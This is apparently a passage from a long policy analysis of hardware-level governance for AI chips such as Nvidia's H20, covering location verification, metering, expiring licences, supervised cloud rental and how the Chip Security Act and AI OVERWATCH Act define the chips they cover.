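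Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of location verification on H100s, which used ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. It also explains that satellite navigation wouldn't work because the signals are too weak inside a data centre and too easy to fake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 possible mechanisms by readiness. It puts software-based location verification in the "near-term" group, which needs engineering but no new research. A version built into tamper-resistant hardware would need research first.

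Ansari cites a cost estimate of under $1 million over several years, using several dozen landmark servers. According to Transformer, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expects 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A year at the top of that range would cost about as much as a thousand H20s.

The method's weak point is the chip's secret key, because the check is reliable only while the key stays inside the chip and the reply comes from that chip. Ansari treats large-scale spoofing as a theoretical concern for now, but a state with the chips in its own laboratories is much harder to defend against than a reseller seeking a quick profit.

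### What a location check shows about an H20

When the US bars the H20 from China, a location check would help detect smuggling of it, as with any other restricted chip. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers usually import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia through a shell company, relabel them and ship them on. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000. If a chip had been responding to location checks from near Kuala Lumpur and then stopped, investigators would have an early lead.

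Counting chips by hand is a poor substitute because it shows only where they were on the day of the visit, and they can be moved the next day. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, is under investigation over suspected smuggling to China, which it denies. Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that the company had "counted every one" of the chips, according to *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* in Tom's Hardware.

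When the US licenses the H20 for China, a reply from China tells it nothing new. The check could still be of some use in three cases:

- The chip leaves China for a country that may not have it, such as Iran. The check would notice, though a Chinese company that is short of chips has little reason to sell them on.
- The licence names a site. A reply within 0.1 ms places the chip within about 10 km of the server (15 km by the cautious rule), which can show that it has stayed near the named data centre but can't tell that building from a military one down the road. Somebody whom Washington trusts would also have to run servers in Chinese cities, and Beijing would have to let them.
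- The licence limits how many chips a buyer may put together. Inspectors could count how many chips reply from near one site, but not how many of them work as one system.

A limit on cluster size matters because US law already has one, the supercomputer rule. It applies to a space of 41,600 cubic feet, about the size of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. Light crosses that room in about a tenth of a microsecond, which is far too short for an internet ping to measure.

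A mandate for new exports would also not cover the H20s that China already has, probably more than a million. Their owners would have to install any new firmware themselves, and they seem to have little reason to.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The final text of the Chip Security Act was still unpublished in early December 2026, but Eastland's sources said it had changed little. The version Huizenga (2026) proposed to the House on 28 June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is therefore a reasonable but not certain guide to the final text.

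It would give the Commerce Department a year to issue a rule, with a report to Congress after 210 days and a draft rule after 270. From then on, every covered chip sent abroad, or passed from one holder to another within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism". The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether the chip has been illegally diverted to a destination of concern, meaning China or any other country under a US arms embargo, plus any that the department adds. (Which chips count as covered is a separate problem.)

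Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. The text accepts:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American-owned operator that keeps secure control of them or from another body the department considers reliable;
- location verification by ping, using software or firmware;
- anything else that the department decides can show with significant confidence that no illegal diversion has happened.

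The department could demand different mechanisms in different regions or from different companies. For example, an American cloud company in Finland might only have to send in statements, while a new company in Malaysia might have to accept pings. The department could also keep a register of each chip's location and current user, and require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be.

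Nothing in the bill "may be construed to direct" the department to require a mechanism that hinders the chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in certain places). The same wording applies to location verification that needs physical changes to hardware and to any requirement for chips inside the United States. This is weaker than a ban on kill switches, which is how people often describe it, and it leaves the department's powers under other laws intact. After two years the department would start annual reviews of stronger mechanisms, and it could then require those it found appropriate.

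The bill would have the mechanism test for illegal diversion, and a licensed H20 in a Chinese data centre has not been diverted. The exporter could therefore comply fully without the US learning whether the chip was being used to answer customers' questions or to train the next DeepSeek model. The register of users might provide some information if the buyer resold the chip inside China, but only if someone there reported the sale truthfully.

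### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the dispute over feasibility

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025, already does part of this. Data-centre owners install the program on their servers, and it sends data on the chips' health, use and configuration to a service that Nvidia runs. It also estimates where the chips are, partly from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware. Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the program can't switch a chip off or change what it does. She thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since owners could decline to install it.

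Nvidia has since moved towards making Fleet Intelligence mandatory for some companies. By early November 2026 it reportedly required companies in South-East Asia to use the program if they wanted to become official cloud partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it "will require" neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. The neoclouds are to use the program to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia set no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and no penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

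The program covers over 100,000 chips, which is enough for a serious trial but less than a tenth of the H20s alone that Nvidia is thought to have made in 2024.

The H20 gets a weaker version of Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia's technical description lists Hopper, the H20's generation, among the supported chips, but offers attestation only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. In attestation, the chip signs measurements of its own firmware and settings, and Nvidia's service compares them with expected values, daily or on demand. Without it, the service has to rely on what the owner's server reports. The limit seems to be in the product rather than the chip, since the H100 demonstration relied on a Hopper chip's ability to sign a reply. The H20 probably has the same ability, but a regulator would want to test that before relying on it.

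The neocloud requirement also leaves out most H20s because the large orders came from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, internet companies with their own data centres in China.

The feasibility of a mandate has been disputed since the bill's sponsors claimed in May 2025 that the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body for American chipmakers that includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. When he discussed the technical questions with Nvidia's representatives, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing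 and did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Foster wants the bill to pass, so his memory of a private conversation isn't strong evidence. Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence, because a company that tells its foreign customers to verify their chips' location for government audits can hardly claim that nobody can do it. But the association also speaks for other chipmakers, which may not have a similar tool ready. And if "feasible" means that the check would work against an owner determined to defeat it, evidence from 100,000 chips belonging to mostly willing customers isn't conclusive.

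The bill also accepts audits and statements, so it doesn't depend on the answer. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports, again citing MIT Technology Review, that pings are the hardest option to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, found in September that pings were also the cheapest.

### Limits on links between chips

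Another kind of feature would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with chips outside a small approved group, to stop a buyer from joining thousands of chips into one training system. Ansari describes one such proposal, which arose from a BIS request for comment. Chips would keep their fast links within the group, but communication beyond it would stay below 1 GB/s.

This would slow some jobs more than others. Suppose a developer pretrains a dense model with 70 billion weights on 10,000 H20s, in approved groups of eight, and each step covers 16 million tokens. At 40% utilisation, the arithmetic takes about 11 seconds per step. The groups then have to combine their results. With 16-bit numbers and the usual method, each chip sends about 35 GB, which takes 35 seconds at 1 GB/s. Each step would therefore take three to four times as long as the arithmetic alone.

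Rollouts need far less communication. Each group of eight chips holds a full copy of the model and works independently until new weights arrive. At one byte per weight, each chip has to receive about 9 GB. This takes 9 seconds, while a round of the reinforcement-learning loop typically lasts several minutes. The developer can also send most of the weights in the background, as Gao and colleagues did.

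Serving needs even less, since the weights rarely change. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro fits on a single machine with eight of the larger-memory H20s. Big operators could still serve models, but they would lose some of the efficiency they gain by spreading a mixture-of-experts model over several machines. Those that run prefill and decode on separate machines would also have to keep the cache traffic small.

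On an H20, this feature would mostly block pretraining, which the chip does badly anyway, and would barely affect the uses it is best at. The feature fits the concern about supercomputers that reportedly led to the April 2025 restriction, but it would do little for someone worried about inference.

It is also far from ready. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and found no published analysis of what speed would prevent frontier training while allowing ordinary scientific computing. Training methods that require less communication are also improving, and start-ups have already pretrained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

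Checking the links between chips may be more useful than slowing them down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware-security and policy researchers, proposes encrypting these links so that the system can show which chips are working together. An inspector could then check compliance with the supercomputer limit of about 2,700 H20s, which isn't possible with pings. But 2,700 chips in separate groups of eight could still serve models and generate rollouts.

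### Metering

A meter would count the work a chip does and report it, or stop the chip when it reached an allowance. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling some essential piece of logic. One design uses 10,000 blocks of under 40,000 transistors each. That is 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case, which watches everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.
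- The performance counters that the H100 already has. These would be the cheapest to use and the easiest to tamper with, because Nvidia built them for debugging.

The first two features have no working prototype. One estimate is that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have the feature, so a programme that started now would take effect in the 2030s. It would apply to future H20-class chips but not to the H20 itself, since nobody can add circuits to a finished chip.

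Most proposals count arithmetic operations because training thresholds are defined that way, but this count is badly misleading on an inference chip. The table shows how heavily one H20 is used in the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model, leaving out the key-value cache.

| Job on one H20 | Share of peak computing speed | Share of peak memory bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decode, 1 sequence | 3% | 100% |
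| Decode, 16 sequences | 43% | 100% |
| Decode, 128 sequences | 100% | 29% |
| Prefill, 2,000-token prompt | 100% | 2% |

An allowance of operations that lasts an H20 one day in prefill would last it 37 days if it decoded for one user at a time. For an H100, the figure would be 295 days. Similarly, if a developer did the rollouts for reinforcement learning on H20s and the updates elsewhere, a meter on the H20s would record only about a quarter of the operations.

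Counting memory traffic instead would make the opposite mistake and leave prefill almost uncounted. A meter could count whichever resource the chip is using more heavily, and the H100's counters record both memory accesses and operations. But the result would be close to a measure of how long the chip was busy, and counting hours is simpler.

The purpose of a usage cap is also unclear. Letting a Chinese company buy 100,000 H20s and use each one half the time would have much the same result as letting it buy 50,000 without a cap. The cap's only advantage is that the US could tighten or loosen it after the sale. No realistic cap would stop someone from running a few dangerous tasks, since those take few chips.

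### Licences that expire

A chip with an expiring licence needs a new digital permit periodically and stops working properly without one. This is the only feature here that would let the US reverse its decision about chips already sold. It also doesn't require monitoring what the chip is doing, so it avoids the problem of counting decode.

To disable an inference chip when its licence expires, the penalty has to reduce memory bandwidth as well as computing speed, or stop the chip altogether. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND, an American research organisation, in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its computing performance. If that limit applied only to arithmetic, an H20 could do about 3 trillion operations per second. The 70-billion-weight model needs 0.14 trillion per token, so by the roofline rule the chip could still generate 21 tokens per second for a single user, down from 57.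 An H100 would not slow down for a single user, because even 1% of its computing speed is more than its memory can supply with data. Total output in large batches would drop by about 99% on both chips, which would ruin a commercial service but not a small team with one important job.

Ansari thinks licensing that could withstand a determined state needs research and development, and considers the main objection to remote shutdown political. Few governments would want to depend on chips that Washington could turn off. The June text of the Chip Security Act doesn't direct anyone to build such a feature, but Foster has announced a bill for next year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would verify the licence before it could connect, according to Infobae.

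### Telling rollouts from ordinary serving

Suppose the US sold H20s for commercial inference only and wanted to know if a buyer was using them to train models. The weight updates in training are fairly easy to recognise. Ansari reports that classifiers using power draw, network traffic and processor use have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though only when the operator wasn't trying to hide it. But a developer can run the updates on other chips in another city. The H20s would then only generate text, often with the same software that companies use to serve customers.

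There are still differences that an inspector might look for:

- New weights arrive every few minutes. A company serving customers usually keeps the same weights for weeks.
- The model attempts the same task many times. Some products do this as well, to pick the best answer.
- The work comes in batches that start together and end with a few slow stragglers, whereas customers come and go through the day. Asynchronous training makes this difference smaller.
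- The output goes to a scoring program and then to the machines that do the updates.

Frequent weight updates are the best clue that a chip is generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, because rollouts have to come from a nearly up-to-date model. A buyer who updated the weights only once a week to look like an ordinary service would lose much of the benefit of reinforcement learning.

Workload attestation could in principle turn this clue into evidence. Each time the chip loaded a model, it would sign a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights do but doesn't reveal them. Hundreds of different fingerprints a day would point strongly to rollouts. Hopper chips already have the foundations for this, since the H100 has a protected area for code and data and can sign reports about its own state. But Ansari writes that Nvidia's version does not yet cover jobs that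 span several chips, as any frontier-sized model does. Earlier work he cites concluded that a workload could not yet be checked in detail without looking at the customer's code or data.

Even a perfect record of weights would not reveal one important use, generating synthetic training data. A developer can run one unchanged model for months, save its answers and train the next model on them elsewhere. Until somebody uses those answers for training, the work is the same as serving, so no feature on the chip could distinguish the two.

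### Features compared with refusing sale or renting access

Governance features are an alternative to two simpler policies. The US can block H20 sales to China, or it can keep the chips outside China and let Chinese companies rent them from a provider that monitors what the companies do with them.

| Policy | What it does about smuggling | What it does about use by permitted Chinese customers | Ready now? |
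| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse sale | Relies on ordinary investigation | No new chips to use | Yes |
| Refuse sale, with location verification on chips sold elsewhere | Gives early warning | No new chips to use | Mostly |
| Sell, with location verification | Removes most of the reason to smuggle | Shows the country and perhaps the area | Mostly |
| Sell, with licences that expire | Can disable smuggled chips | Lets the US stop use later | No |
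| Rent through a supervised cloud | Still has to check that the provider keeps the chips | Identifies customers, counts hours and can cut them off | Yes |

Location verification works best alongside a refusal to sell the chips to China. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Transformer that it makes sense only if the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips. If it is instead a condition of a licensed sale, the buyer still gets all of the computing power, and the seller gets a record of where the chips went. Someone who thinks that H20s would make a dangerous difference to Chinese AI should not accept location verification as a substitute for keeping them out of China.

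A more hopeful view is that governance features could let governments relax export controls. O'Gara and colleagues argue that if regulators could see how chips were being used, they would have less need to stop the chips from reaching rival countries, but they concede that regulators might need an extremely high level of confidence. The June text of the Chip Security Act allows for a modest version of this by requiring a report to Congress to include any recommendations for more flexible export rules for chips that have the security mechanisms. This approach is sensible for Malaysia, where the US mainly worries that chips will leave the country, but it doesn't help with sales to China, where the worry is what a lawful owner will do with them.

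A supervised cloud addresses that worry better than anything now available on the chip. For billing, the provider already records which chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected. Because it charges by the hour, these records include time spent on decode. The provider can also see large files of new weights arriving every few minutes, and it can close an account the same day. None of this needs new hardware, and Ansari rates both the records and the ability to cut off access as deployable today.

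However, the provider has to be honest, and a customer can split its work among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Chinese developers would also have to put their unreleased models on machines under American supervision, which many would refuse to do if they had any alternative. Outside China, a provider can usually buy better chips than the H20, so it would have little reason to stock H20s, except that a data centre containing only H20s seems to fall outside the November 2026 rule on remote access. A provider that chose H20s for that reason would lack the supervision that makes renting safer than selling.

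## How a rule would have to define the chips it covers

The two AI chip bills in the defence package define the chips they cover differently, and the difference matters most for the H20. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which restricts sales to China, has a memory-bandwidth test that the H20 easily meets. The Chip Security Act, which would require governance features, has no such test. As of June 2026, it would cover the H20 only if the Commerce Department judged the chip similar enough to those on the export-control list. The final text of both bills was still unpublished in early December.

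### Whether the Chip Security Act reaches the H20

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced in May, defines the chips it covers by their entries on the US export control list. It covers chips in 3A090, computers in 4A090, and two ".z" entries for products that are controlled for another reason but also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 thresholds. It also covers any entry that replaces these or is "substantially similar" to them. The H20's total processing performance and performance density keep it out of 3A090, so this version does not cover it. U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, uses the same entries but lets the Commerce Department narrow them to products marketed for AI data centres.

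Huizenga's June 2026 version covers products in 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related entries, "or other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". The 2025 version required the similarity to be between list entries, but this wording also allows similarity between chips, so an H20 could qualify by resembling an H100.

There is a fair case that a rule covering the H100 should also cover the H20. The two chips belong to the same generation and have the same interconnect, and the H20 has more memory and is faster at decode in small batches. BIS also considered the H20 important enough to restrict in April 2025. But export classification 3A090 sorts chips by computing speed, and the H20 has 15% of the H100's.

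Nvidia's lawyers could also point to the AI OVERWATCH Act, whose definition has almost the same phrase about similar items but adds a separate bandwidth test. If the phrase already covered chips like the H20, that test would be unnecessary, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a law redundant. But the definition also repeats the TPP thresholds of 3A090, so its drafters evidently didn't mind some redundancy, which weakens the argument.

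The department could probably defend including the H20, but the June text doesn't require it to do so. Under the text, the department must revise the definition "routinely", but only to keep it limited to data-centre products.

BIS could more cleanly add a bandwidth test to 3A090 itself. The Chip Security Act refers to that list entry without fixing a date, so the Act's coverage would change with the list. But H20s would then also need an export licence wherever 3A090 requires one, so BIS could not use this route to require governance features on the H20 while leaving its sale unrestricted.

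### The bandwidth test in the AI OVERWATCH Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April, covers data-centre chips that are in 3A090 or similar to those that are. It also covers any that meet one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more;
- a DRAM bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, an interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s or more, or a sum of the two of 1,700 GB/s or more.

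DRAM is the usual kind of main memory and includes the H20's stacked memory. The H20's DRAM bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s and its sum of 4,900 GB/s are each nearly three times what the bill allows. An amendment Representative Brian Mast offered in the House in June has the same limits.

An earlier Senate proposal, the SAFE Chips Act, set the three bandwidth limits at 4,100, 1,100 and 5,000 GB/s. The H20's figures are 4,000, 900 and 4,900, so it falls below all three by a small margin. The drafters seem to have chosen the limits to exempt the H20 and restrict anything better.

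Whether the H20 exceeds the limit on combined memory and interconnect bandwidth depends on how interconnect bandwidth is defined. BIS defines it as the total rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the connection to its host computer, which adds 128 GB/s on Hopper chips. By this definition, the H20's interconnect bandwidth is 1,028 GB/s, still below the limit of 1,100, but its combined bandwidth is 5,028 GB/s, which is over the limit. The AI OVERWATCH Act defines neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect bandwidth. This doesn't affect the H20, which is far above the Act's limits, but it would matter for a chip designed to sit just below them.

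Being covered by this bill does not mean a permanent ban. After an initial freeze, the government could license covered chips for China if it gave Congress certain assurances at least 30 days beforehand. The ban applies to a smaller group of "restricted" chips, and the tests for that group leave out bandwidth:

- For older chips, the limit is a TPP of 21,000, or a density of 21 with a TPP of at least 1,600. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,830 and a density of about 19, falls just short.
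- For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the limits are the ordinary TPP and density tests in the list above.

A new chip with the H20's computing speed and die size but twice its memory bandwidth would therefore stay out of the restricted group, and Nvidia could apply for a licence to sell it in China. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 on the same die could never get a licence, however slow its memory was. Under the bill, the H20's bandwidth is a reason to require a licence but not to refuse one.

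An H20 could end up with governance features through its export licence even if the Chip Security Act didn't cover it. The government would have to certify, among other assurances, that the export has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer doesn't support military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. A location check couldn't show that, but a licence might require some other feature, or only inspections and contract terms.

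The AI OVERWATCH Act would require a licence only when the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, is based in China or another country of concern. If a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent ordered 10,000 H20s, the Act would not require a licence. The Chip Security Act would not require a location check either, unless the Commerce Department treated the H20 as a similar item. Location checks are best at detecting smuggling through third countries, but H20 sales to those countries might not be checked at all. The closest attention would go to sales to countries of concern, where a location check adds least.

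### The January 2026 rule for the H200

The H200 rule also caps memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) offers case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS set these limits to fit chips already on sale. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a vendor's blog post, lists AMD's MI325X with a TPP of 20,800, within 1% of the cap, and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s.

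Unlike the tests in the bills, this cap only determines how BIS reviews licence applications for chips that already need a licence. An H20 is well below both limits, but that does not determine whether it needs a licence.

The rule is still a useful precedent because it shows BIS can write a precise bandwidth test. It defines DRAM bandwidth as the total data rate between the chip and its memory, wherever that memory is, and excludes remote memory only if the interconnect bandwidth already includes it. Before export, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, and may do so by testing a sample from each batch. A rule requiring governance features could use the same definitions and laboratories.

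### Seven chips under each definition

The table applies the definitions to the chips discussed so far, including the newer H20 with 141 GB of memory. The figures in the last three rows come from the makers' advertised specifications, with Nvidia's speeds halved where they include sparsity. Nvidia advertises 30,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for the Rubin CPX. If that figure includes sparsity, the chip's TPP is 60,000; otherwise it is higher. AMD has not published a full specification for the MI308, so its memory is assumed to match that of the MI300X, the chip it derives from. The MI308 was presumably outside 3A090, since the government needed a special notice to restrict it.

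| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip Security Act, 2025 | Chip Security Act, June 2026 | AI OVERWATCH Act | SAFE Chips Act (bandwidth test only) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20, 96 GB | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | Only as a similar item | Yes, by bandwidth | No, or barely |
| H20, 141 GB | 2,368 | 4,800 | No | Only as a similar item | Yes, by bandwidth | Yes |
| AMD MI308 | Not published | about 5,300 | No | Only as a similar item | Yes, by bandwidth | Yes |
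| H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by both | Yes |
| RTX 5090 (gaming card) | about 6,700 | 1,792 | Yes, unless narrowed | Exempt | Exempt | No |
| Rubin CPX (prefill) | at least 60,000 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes, and restricted | No |
| Groq's first chip (on-chip memory) | 6,000 | none | Yes | Yes | Yes, by TPP | No |

All seven are below both caps in the H200 rule except the Rubin CPX, whose TPP is too high.

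A rule that covered only chips controlled under export-control entry 3A090 would miss the whole H20 class, because a chip belongs to that class only if its total processing performance is below the entry's thresholds. The SAFE Chips Act's test would exempt the older version of the H20 but cover a newer one with the same computing speed and 20% more memory bandwidth. That is defensible if the aim is to keep chips sold in China at their 2025 level, but the older version is already good enough for generating rollouts in reinforcement learning.

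The AI OVERWATCH Act's test covers every H20-class chip in the table, but its limit of 1,400 GB/s is only about 42% of the H100's bandwidth, so it would also cover slower, non-flagship chips. Nvidia's best gaming card already exceeds the limit, and more such chips will as memory improves. BIS could not adjust the figures until two years after it had sent Congress a required strategy for AI, and any change would need a majority vote of an inter-agency committee.

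The interconnect test may also catch chips that do not run AI models. A modern network switch chip can move 51.2 terabits per second, or 6,400 GB/s, nearly six times the limit. The June version of the Chip Security Act exempts switch chips by name. The AI OVERWATCH Act exempts only ordinary central processors and products not meant for data centres, so it would cover such a switch chip if the chip counted as having a "digital processing unit".

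### The exemption for chips outside data centres

Both bills exempt chips that are "not designed or marketed" for data centres, whatever their performance. The exemption in 3A090 is narrower because it covers only chips with a TPP below 4,800. An RTX 5090 is above that level and needs a licence for China under the existing list, but both bills would exempt it from their feature mandates.

This leaves out a lot of computing power. Three RTX 5090s together have the same 96 GB of memory as one H20, with a third more memory bandwidth and about 8.5 times the computing speed. They lack a fast direct link to one another, so they would be awkward to use for a large model, but they could produce rollouts for a small one. *CTRL*, for example, tested its training method on the older RTX 4090.

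The exemption for gaming cards is still sensible, because most buyers use them for games and a mandate would have the US government checking the location of private computers around the world. Its exact wording matters more. The July 2025 draft based the exemption only on how a product was marketed, which the seller controls. The 2026 bills also base it on what the product was designed for, so Nvidia couldn't exempt an H20 by advertising it to hobbyists. A card with an ordinary fan and video outputs would be harder to classify if most of its buyers turned out to be data centres.

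### How designers respond to a line

Nvidia has responded to each rule by reducing only what the rule measured. It first cut interconnect speed on the A800, then computing speed on the H20.

The October 2023 rule created a "grey zone" for chips that fell below its main limits but still went against its purpose, according to *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a law-firm briefing on Mondaq. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling these chips, which gave BIS a chance to object. But the grey zone had its own numerical limits, and the H20 fell just below those too.

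A limit on memory bandwidth would lead designers to reduce bandwidth. They could fit fewer stacks of fast memory or switch to the cheaper graphics memory that gaming cards use. Nvidia has already done this. Reuters reported in August 2025 that the RTX 6000D, a chip for the Chinese market, used graphics memory and had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s, just below the limit now in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The RTX 5090 D V2, the second version of Nvidia's top gaming card for China, has 1,344 GB/s, down from 1,792 GB/s in the original.

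Such a chip would be much worse than the H20 at decode. For a 70-billion-weight model with 8-bit weights, 1,399 GB/s of memory bandwidth allows about 20 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 57 on the H20. A buyer would need about 2.9 of these chips to match the memory bandwidth of one H20. Joining them would also be hard, because the 1,700 GB/s limit on the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth would leave only 300 GB/s for interconnect, a third of what the H20 has. For a large operator, this makes the limit on the sum the most important of the three limits.

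A designer determined to keep a fast decode chip would have other options:

- Hold the weights in on-chip memory. The limit applies to DRAM, so Groq's first chip has no countable memory bandwidth at all, although its on-chip memory delivers about 80,000 GB/s. Its TPP of 6,000 brings it under control anyway, but a designer could cut that to just under 1,600 and escape every test in the bill. The loss would hardly matter for decode in small batches. The drawback is capacity. At 230 MB per chip, the 70-billion-weight model would need about 300 chips.
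- Put several smaller chips in one package. BIS's definition of interconnect leaves out links between chips in the same package, so these could be as fast as the designer liked. The bandwidth tests must therefore apply to the package as a whole, or four chips with 1,399 GB/s each could pass as four harmless products.

The on-chip gap is hard to close because nearly every processor has some very fast on-chip memory as a cache, so a limit on all memory bandwidth would cover almost every processor. A rule could count on-chip memory only above a certain size, but the standard H100 has a 50 MB cache and Groq's chip has 230 MB of memory, which leaves little room for a lasting threshold.

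Chip designers have less reason to avoid a feature mandate than a ban. Nvidia made the H20 because it could not sell a faster chip in China at all. If exceeding the threshold only meant adding a location check through firmware, few companies would make a chip worse to avoid the check, though they might if buyers strongly objected to it. Unless buyers object that strongly, a low threshold such as 1,400 GB/s is safer in a feature mandate than in a licensing rule, because covering too many chips does less harm and leads to less evasion.

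The H200 rule also discourages chipmakers from designing to the threshold, and it does so without setting a technical limit. It caps exports to China at half of American sales of the same chip, so a chip made only for China could not be exported there at all. The rule's introduction also limits it to chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it. A future China-only chip like the H20 would fail both conditions. These conditions wouldn't directly help a feature mandate, but they show that a regulator can make China-only versions pointless without predicting their designs.

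### Other ways to measure a chip

There is no agreed technical answer to which chips matter. James Petrie and colleagues proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), a secure processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce rules on its use. They leave open which chips count as AI-relevant. Their design would work on whatever chips a government chose, so whoever writes the rule would have to decide which chips it covers.

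A ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth would identify decode chips neatly but would not measure how powerful they are, so it would cover ordinary computer processors and miss the H200. A designer could even avoid the rule by making the chip faster at arithmetic. Adding a minimum bandwidth would exclude the ordinary processors, but the ratio would then add very little, because any chip with a TPP below 4,800 and a bandwidth of at least 4,000 GB/s already has a ratio below 150.

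A combined score would let strength in one resource offset weakness in the other. One simple version compares each chip with the H100:

score = √((TPP ÷ 15,830) × (memory bandwidth ÷ 3,350))

| Chip | Computing speed (H100 = 1) | Memory bandwidth (H100 = 1) | Combined score | Machine balance (8-bit operations per byte) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 0.42 | 74 |
| RTX 5090 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 468 |
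| H100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 591 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.20 | 412 |

The H20's score of 0.42 reasonably summarises a chip that falls well behind the H100 under commercial load but beats it for a single user. The gaming card scores higher, however, so any limit that covered the H20 would also cover the gaming card without the data-centre exemption. Designers could also trade computing speed and bandwidth against each other. A chip with half the H20's computing speed and twice its bandwidth would score the same but decode much faster in small batches.

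Measured inference throughput depends on much more than the chip, though it seems like the most direct test because it measures what people are worried about. An H20's output in LMSYS's tests varied about tenfold with the batch size, and the choice of test model could determine whether the H20 or the H800 looked more dangerous. Throughput can also rise as software improves after a chip goes on sale, and a seller hoping to stay below the limit would have an incentive to submit poor software for the test.

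A laboratory could avoid most of these problems by measuring memory bandwidth directly. The test program would only have to read memory as fast as possible, so it would need no language model and leave little to tune. The laboratories in the H200 rule already have to confirm a chip's memory bandwidth.

A rule could instead limit total holdings, since a few H20s make no difference to frontier AI but tens of thousands do. The November 2026 rule on remote access is the working example, with a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP per customer. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that companies already providing more than this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers some uses of remote access, namely training or supplying models for Chinese companies.

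A limit that counts only TPP lets a customer reach about 5,070 H20s. BIS could add a second limit on total memory bandwidth of about 2,500 TB/s, which is the bandwidth of the 760 H100s that the rule now allows. That would stop a customer at roughly 625 H20s. National Law Review reports that BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so people can still propose this limit. The rule would also have to cover the H20, which it currently does not.

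The AI OVERWATCH Act has a similar weakness in its use of totals. Before licensing a sale, the government would have to certify that the sale won't damage the American lead in installed "processing power". If officials measured that in total processing performance (TPP), a million H20s would count as only 150,000 H100s. Eastland reports that the final bill also has provisions on remote access, which might use yet another measure.

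A feature mandate can't define the chips it covers by an owner's total alone, because a manufacturer has to build in a hardware feature before anyone knows who will own the chip. But the Huizenga text lets the department vary its requirements by company and region, so it could use totals to decide who has to switch a feature on. For example, it could require manufacturers to build the ability to answer location checks into every data-centre chip above 1,400 GB/s, but require only owners of more than, say, 1,000 such chips to respond to the checks. Smugglers could split their orders among shell companies to stay below that number, so the department would have to count related companies together, as the remote-access rule does with linked data centres.

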